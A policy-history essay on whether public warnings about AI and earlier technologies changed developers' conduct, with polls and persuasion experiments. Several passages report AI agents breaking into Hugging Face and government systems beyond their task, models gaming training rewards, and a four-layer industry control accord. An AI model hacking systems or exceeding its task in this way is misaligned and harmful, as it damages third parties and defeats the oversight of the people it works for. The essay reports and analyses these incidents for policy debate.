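| Gene splicing, 1971–76 | Credit, then patents | Before and just after the first experiments | Scientists paused, then worked under rules |
| Embryo editing, 2015–18 | Fame, and possibly later business | Before the first births | He Jiankui went ahead |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Standing among researchers and, later, investors | After training | OpenAI delayed full release by nine months |

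Scientists may discuss dangers early when their field is small, commercial stakes are low and they would lose little by pausing. Gene splicing fits this pattern well. GPT-2 fits it partly, since OpenAI had no sales to lose but had already trained the model before it publicly warned of the dangers.

A small field isn't enough to make scientists agree on restraint. In early 1939 only two groups in the world were running the crucial experiment, and they still couldn't agree. Low commercial stakes aren't enough either, as Joliot's decision to publish shows, and they may not be necessary, since CRISPR's pioneers had valuable companies in 2015 and still called for restraint.

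How much scientists stood to lose by pausing explains more of the record. The CRISPR companies gave up a use that they had no plans to sell, and OpenAI delayed a model that earned nothing. By pausing, Joliot would have risked losing a historic discovery to Fermi. But this explanation can easily become circular if we infer that scientists had little to lose from the fact that they agreed to pause. To avoid that, someone would have to estimate the potential losses beforehand, including those to junior people such as Mertz.

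The attempts also differed in whether anyone could enforce them. Journal editors could keep a paper out of print in 1940, and the NIH could withdraw a grant after 1976. The organisers of the 2015 summit had no such power over a laboratory in Shenzhen, and OpenAI had none over the researchers at Brown. Enforcement may therefore explain why some restraint lasted, but it can't explain why the discussion began or why the biologists' voluntary halt in 1974 held for months before any agency had written rules.

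With so few cases and so many differences between them, some feature will always seem to explain the outcomes. These cases are also famous largely because scientists spoke up. Fields where nobody raised the alarm left historians no event like the Asilomar conference to study, which makes early discussion look more common than it probably is.

Other cases could give a different impression. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, only a couple of years after it went on sale. The companies had a lot of money at stake and kept selling it for decades. That supports the incentive explanation, but it is another hand-picked example. A fair test would list new technologies without regard to how their makers behaved, then record for each one the money at stake, the cost of a pause and when somebody first raised the danger.

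## Public warnings from 2014 to 2026 and what developers did next

Unlike Szilard and Franck, who gave their warnings in private, people worried about AI have mostly published theirs in newspapers and on websites, so anyone can check what they asked for and what developers did afterwards. It is harder to tell whether developers acted because of a warning, especially in 2026, when warnings and security failures came within weeks of each other.

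### An article, a letter and $10 million

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* ran an article by Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was seriously studying the danger. They asked readers to think about how to improve the odds of a good outcome, but didn't address any company or propose any rules.

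None of the four was selling AI, and the systems they had in mind did not exist yet, so they were speaking at the earliest of the five moments for discussing safety. Their article attracted a lot of attention, but nobody can separate its effect from that of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer. No developer appears to have changed its plans.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter in favour of more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun signed it. The letter contained no request to slow down, so LeCun could sign it comfortably.

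Within days Musk promised the institute $10 million for such research. That July it awarded about $7 million, most of it from Musk, to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. This warning has the best-documented result of them all, because the organisation that published the letter also gave out the money. But Musk was already worried about AI in 2014, so he might have paid for the research without the letter.

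### Fear as a reason to build

The same fears helped lead to the creation of OpenAI, a new competitor to Google. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

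Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December. Backers pledged $1 billion and eventually gave the non-profit about $135 million, still almost twenty times the value of the safety grants. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, had been critical to the decision to start the company. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the remark is consistent with his email.

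A warning that AI could overpower humanity implies that AI will be extremely powerful. Someone who believes this and expects others to build the technology regardless may decide to build it first. Similarly, in Tan's model, a player who expects a rival to deploy will hurry more if a catastrophe looks worse.

OpenAI's founding sped up AI development, but it also gave researchers such as Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei a place to develop training from human feedback, which they saw as safety work. Amodei later left to start Anthropic for similar reasons. He writes that he expected a careful company to make the total risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic.

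In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's example can make rivals more careful but objects that its progress also makes them race harder. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### Two appeals in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to request that every lab stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually joined them.

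No major lab announced a pause. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI could therefore have agreed to much of the request with little immediate change to its plans. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4.

Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. According to state records, he had incorporated it on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he can't have got the idea from the letter. He still went ahead with the company after signing. A pause by the leading developers would also have helped a newcomer catch up, so his signature is poor evidence that he was willing to give anything up.

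In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the request was premature, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their dangers, Amodei writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is the ignorance explanation, though Amodei now believes that the period of ignorance is over.

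His objection is reasonable for laboratory research. But the letter's signatories also wanted developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules, and to work with governments on ways to oversee the industry. Neither task required a more capable model. Three years later, more than a thousand lab employees, including Amodei, complained that the world still had no tools for deliberately slowing AI down.

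On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Rival executives could all agree to it partly because it didn't say who should do what.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to the extinction statement almost at once, saying that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". In July seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including outside testing before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety.

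The statement was only one of several influences. The White House had already summoned the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May, and by then tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land.

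### A call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names.

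The heads of the leading labs did not sign the statement. Meta kept the superintelligence division it had set up that summer. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team and promised to keep the technology under human control. The statement shows that people who agree about little else can agree to oppose superintelligence, but it had no visible effect on anyone building it.

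### A letter from inside the labs

In a 38-page essay in January 2026, Amodei warned that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had often used exaggerated language. Four weeks later, Anthropic dropped its conditional promise to pause training.

The next appeal came on 28 July, when 1,134 employees of frontier labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

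The AI staff who signed the letter asked the American government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A lab could support the letter without giving up anything at the time, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

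The signatures are still informative because they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, all of whom would have to work under any limits that followed. In the letter, people with large commercial incentives also discussed the safety of systems that didn't yet exist. But the signatories were a minority of the industry, since Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by November.

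John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, cooperating works only if others cooperate too, so each person needs to know that the others are also worried, and a public list of names shows them that. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

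The closest thing to the international effort they requested came in September, when the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei has welcomed the agreement. A hotline can help the two countries respond to an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development in either one, and there is no evidence that the letter led to the agreement.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown

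On 12 September Amodei went further than he or the letter had before, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, acting as a group and attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

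His plan had three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that parts of the second were "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree with each other.

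Rivals responded the same day. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators similar access, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

Evaluators' access was the only thing outsiders could soon check. Agreeing that everyone should slow down committed nobody to a date or a limit. Musk's support is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres and he has an interest in its success. A company that is behind in a race also usually stands to gain when the leaders slow down.

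### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
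| 1 | The company's developers | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the first layer works and that staff fix the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems get fixed |

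The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. The agreement imposes no legal requirements, though it allows for these measures to become law eventually. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Two of the layers, the outside auditor and the independent director, could weaken a conflict of interest because they have less to gain from a release than the executive in charge of it. How much they help will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether directors are willing to overrule a chief executive. A company that ignores its auditor faces embarrassment at most.

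The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent.

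### A president's changing tone

Trump had begun restoring some oversight before that summer's warnings. On 2 June he signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to review the most capable models before release. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Trump's return to the subject but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday.

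Trump at first became more dismissive after Amodei's essay in September. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He signed the Accord two weeks later, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

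In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported on 19 November that he warned foreign leaders about AI's "bad elements" but said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

If warnings changed his mind, they convinced him that the subject deserves attention, not that companies should face binding rules. He could also have moved for other reasons, such as an attack on his own government's computers, which a president might take more seriously than an essay. According to a headline accompanying Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

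Also in November, Christiano, who had helped to invent the industry's methods, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he reasoned that training rewards models for high scores, and models are learning to game the scoring instead of helping people. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Neither man asked for a particular measure in these remarks, and it is too early to look for an effect.

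### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

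Anthropic had also paused the launch of new models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also giving up some capabilities work by moving a significant number of researchers to safety.

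Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead modeled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive and estimated a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

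The estimate is so low because the delay holds up one training run while other research continues. When training starts in January, researchers can use whatever they have learned in the meantime. A waiting period works differently, because it stops each new model from helping to build the next one. The effect therefore repeats with every generation:

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
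|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges and rest on generous assumptions. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, but the figures assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

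Both descriptions of the six-week delay can be right, because a company can fall behind its rivals without much delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. If Anthropic trains its model six weeks late and OpenAI doesn't wait, customers may switch to OpenAI. That risk makes the delay a stronger signal of concern about safety than signing a letter. But the delay by itself gives the industry very little extra time for safety research.

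In the same essay Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days and set the pace of frontier AI development more broadly. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

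Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He believes the alignment problem needs many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in America alone couldn't be long enough. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. Amodei's approach is more practical if a year or two of extra work would be enough, as Amodei hopes, but otherwise it mostly postpones the danger.

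### Warnings or break-ins

The order of events in 2026 makes it difficult to say what moved companies and the government:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary system for reviewing models before release |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI says it will slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns |
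| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and rivals agree |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the Accord |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the training delay |

OpenAI's decision in August came before the resignation and Amodei's essay, and the company gave cybersecurity as its reason. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not quite meet its safety standard. By then OpenAI had both incidents and public criticism to respond to, and either could have led it to raise that standard.

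The wording of the Accord is a better clue to what prompted it. The clause about models hacking other systems closely matches recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, as Mascellino notes. The provision for outside auditors resembles Amodei's first step, but the Accord leaves out his main request, to slow down. If the warnings had been the main cause, the Accord would probably contain some trace of that request, unless the signatories bargained it away.

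OpenAI's conduct also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that the company's leaders had dismissed internal warnings about safety some months before the first break-ins. After the break-ins, OpenAI slowed one model and withheld another. It had already heard similar warnings from similar people, but it acted only when the danger had become visible to everyone. This fits the longer record, in which eleven years of warnings before 2026 had never persuaded a major lab to announce that it was slowing down.

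Incidents don't fully explain when the safety debate reached the general public, though. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but Berkowitz dates the shift to the week of Coxon's resignation in September. Many people seem to have needed someone to tell them what the break-in meant. But more incidents had come to light by September, and METR had published an investigation of the first one in late August, so some of the delay may only reflect how long the facts took to emerge.

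Warnings and incidents can also work together. The break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons for writing his essay, which gave rival executives an occasion to agree in public. The break-in supplied the evidence, and the essay helped competitors see how the others had reacted to it. Seeing this matters in a stag hunt, where cooperating is only worthwhile if others do too, even if the warning contains no new facts.

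### Attention, promises, money and speed

Warnings have been most effective at attracting attention. Fame helped Hawking do this in 2014, but it wasn't necessary in 2026. Coxon, who did the most to attract attention that year, was little known outside the industry. He had given up his job, which may have impressed people more than a famous name.

Promises have often followed warnings, as in July 2023 and September 2026. Companies and governments can withdraw such promises, as Anthropic did with its pause promise and Trump did with Biden's order. Companies are more likely to keep a promise to give evaluators access, because evaluators can tell the public if a lab shuts them out.

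Warnings brought a few million dollars to safety research in 2015, but they also helped to attract far more to OpenAI. Warnings from executives don't seem to deter investors much. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That could be a real sacrifice, though OpenAI would have less need of the stock market if it could raise $30 billion privately.

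The evidence that warnings affected the speed of development is the weakest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei asked for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. Both companies might have moved even faster without the warnings. The only measured estimate of a delay following a warning is the AI Futures Project's two to three days, and Anthropic might have improved its security before training such a valuable model anyway.

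### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies warn of danger because doing so is profitable. One version of this criticism is that executives who describe AI as dangerous are advertising how powerful it is. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement" as well as an assessment of the threat. LeCun, who is also critical of such warnings, thinks they are terrible marketing. The same warning may excite investors and put off customers, or the reverse.

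Another version of the accusation is that big companies want rules their rivals can't afford to follow. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made it in 2023, saying that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya repeated it in September 2026, writing that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

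Sacks went further, telling CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. If somebody had, Coxon's sacrifice would be worthless as evidence. But a company about to sell its shares is very unlikely to have arranged for Hubinger to agree with Coxon in public.

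OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 gives the critics some support. In May Altman told the Senate that he favoured a licensing agency for powerful AI. A week later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's planned AI law, and then backed down. TIME reported that the company had lobbied to weaken that law. This is good evidence that Altman's enthusiasm for regulation had limits, but weaker evidence of a plan to shut out rivals, because a company with such a plan would have had reason to welcome a burdensome law.

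One reply to the critics is that the speaker seems honest. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha doesn't "buy" the charge and sees Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. That may be right, but sincerity is hard to judge from prose, and the lawsuit experiments showed that people can sincerely believe what suits them.

It is more useful to ask whom the rules the speaker wants would burden. Amodei opposes federal legislation that would stop states from passing stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes him, strongly agrees with both positions. These policies would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and regulators, so his support for them is hard to explain as a bid for protection.

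Other requests would also benefit Anthropic. After the September essay, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. She also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, which could seriously restrict open-source developers because they can't recall or monitor a model once people have downloaded it. The effect on competition would be the same whether or not Anthropic intended it.

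The marketing charge also doesn't apply to many of the people who gave the warnings. Hawking had no AI company, nor do the people from politics and the arts who signed alongside Bengio and Hinton have one. Some of them may enjoy the attention or have donors to please, but those incentives are reputational and don't depend on selling AI. The critics have interests too, since Sacks and Palihapitiya have both made their careers as technology investors.

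Sacks proposed his own test of whether the companies were sincere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told both companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, and that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline them. A company that didn't slow down might still be sincere, because it could want everyone to slow down but expect that doing so alone would achieve nothing. Slowing down anyway would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic postponed its training run without waiting for a law or a promise from its rivals.

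## Whether warnings change minds: experiments and polls

In 2026 warnings and break-ins came so close together that nobody can tell from the order of events what effect each had. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears a warning, then comparing their answers with those of people who didn't hear it. They have mostly studied members of the public, whose opinions affect a lab only if voters, customers or recruits act on them.

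### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

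The catastrophe headlines had a small but probably real effect on how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

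Reading about catastrophe didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even after reading about the end of humanity.

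*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It is harder for a ministry to fund work on two problems than for a person to worry about both.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development and whether they supported policies to govern AI. Their main article focuses on beliefs about AI's effects, so it doesn't report whether the headlines made anyone more willing to act.

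A longer warning might change minds more than five headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

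The study had no control group, its co-author gave the talk, and the audience had chosen to hear about a book with that title. Responses differed by how much people said they already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Field found something similar among AI experts, whose concern shifted only slightly and inconclusively after they read material on safety.

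These studies are small, but they suggest that developers are unlikely to learn much from a public warning, since most have already heard the arguments. If a warning changes what they do, it probably does so by changing what other people expect of them.

Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win over the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest.

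### The same message from a different speaker

The claim about prominent people requires that a warning's effect depend on the speaker as well as the content. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and the other participants read a short text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet.

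On a scale from -100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from the news. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the source clearly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

Speakers may still matter. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have credited the scientists in both versions. Neither speaker had an obvious financial stake, and neither did the supposed writers in the experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), in which 1,601 Americans read arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants thought a human policy expert had written the argument, others thought an AI had, and others saw no label. The AI label didn't make the argument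 less persuasive.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people hear the same warning about AI from a chief executive, a celebrity, a former employee and an academic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest thing, a set of focus groups from July and August 2026. Liberal and conservative men and women used a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script in favour of safety rules.

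In July, listeners heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script left out the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious found that this version was much more persuasive, and many listeners were horrified. Most had never heard of the break-in, which had happened the month before.

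The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because between rounds more news about the break-in came out and Engagious changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, the result matches OpenAI's conduct that summer, when it acted after an incident rather than after earlier warnings. It also suggests a more modest role for famous speakers, which is to make sure people hear about the incident.

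### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that a speaker's interests can greatly affect how persuasive they are. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, gave people an argument for either stronger or weaker law enforcement and attributed it to a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he asked for leniency, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he asked for tougher courts.

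Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) proposed in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* that listeners consider whether a speaker's background has distorted what he believes (knowledge bias) and whether his situation has distorted what he is willing to say (reporting bias). A speech in favour of the environment was more persuasive if listeners had expected the speaker to side with business, or if he gave it to a pro-business audience. Their explanation was that listeners who can't attribute a speech to bias are more likely to attribute it to the facts.

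More recent work also suggests that perceived motive affects whether people listen. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes experiments in which people were more willing to listen to opposing views from an AI than from a human, partly because they thought the AI wasn't trying to persuade them.

None of these studies concerned AI catastrophe, so applying them to people who warn about it involves some guesswork.

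When a chief executive asks for regulation, listeners who think it would cost the company money will hear an argument against self-interest, like the criminal's call for tougher courts. If they think it would burden smaller rivals more, the request will seem self-serving, like the criminal's call for leniency.

Many Americans suspect that AI companies propose regulation out of self-interest. In a June survey of 1,690 adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said the companies had designed their proposed rules for the industry mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% said the companies had both motives equally, and a third didn't know. In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56% of computer science professors at leading American research universities called AI executives' requests for regulation disingenuous.

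Rival companies encourage the suspicion that safety warnings are self-interested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political spending groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Those backers have their own reasons to make that accusation. Amodei has acknowledged that the industry has a problem with trust, according to Fortune (2026).

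But people who distrust the executives may still support the rules. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported compulsory publication of safety tests, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky system. Engagious found that its focus groups supported specific rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Even a sincere warning from an executive may therefore be unnecessary for winning public support.

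Jacob Coxon gave up future pay when he resigned from Anthropic, so listeners have little reason to suspect reporting bias. They may still suspect knowledge bias, because spending too long among people who share the same fears can distort an honest person's views. When he told CBS News (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, a sceptic could have believed he was sincere and still doubted his judgement.

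**An academic with no shares** in AI companies gives up nothing by issuing a warning and gains no money from it. That should make the warning more persuasive, but people expect professors to worry, so it lacks the surprise that made the criminal so effective. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI safety, university AI researchers were among the sources Americans trusted most for guidance on the subject, though one in five trusted nobody. ScienceBlog describes research in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists, but people asked about "AI scientists" may well picture someone who works for a company.

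By this reasoning, the employee is the most credible of the three and the executive is the least predictable. Nobody appears to have tested that ranking.

### The same question in 2023 and 2026

Polls can show whether public concern changed after a warning, if the pollster keeps the wording the same. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked Americans how worried they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race", and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with almost identical wording.

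| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The first poll took place 12 days after the letter asking for a six-month pause, so it can't show the letter's effect. But the statement on extinction, the companies' promises to the White House and the British summit all came between the first two polls, and concern was slightly lower in the second than in the first. Concern may have risen in June and faded by November, but the most prominent warnings of 2023 produced no lasting rise in this measure.

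YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about this by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%.

The public heard warnings in those three years, but models also became far more capable, many more people used them, and Trump returned to office and called fears of AI a hoax. If warnings or break-ins alone had caused the change, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they distrusted the people who were speaking. The July focus groups offer some evidence of that distrust. Party politics may also have contributed, though YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that worry was also growing in Britain, where American party loyalties matter much less.

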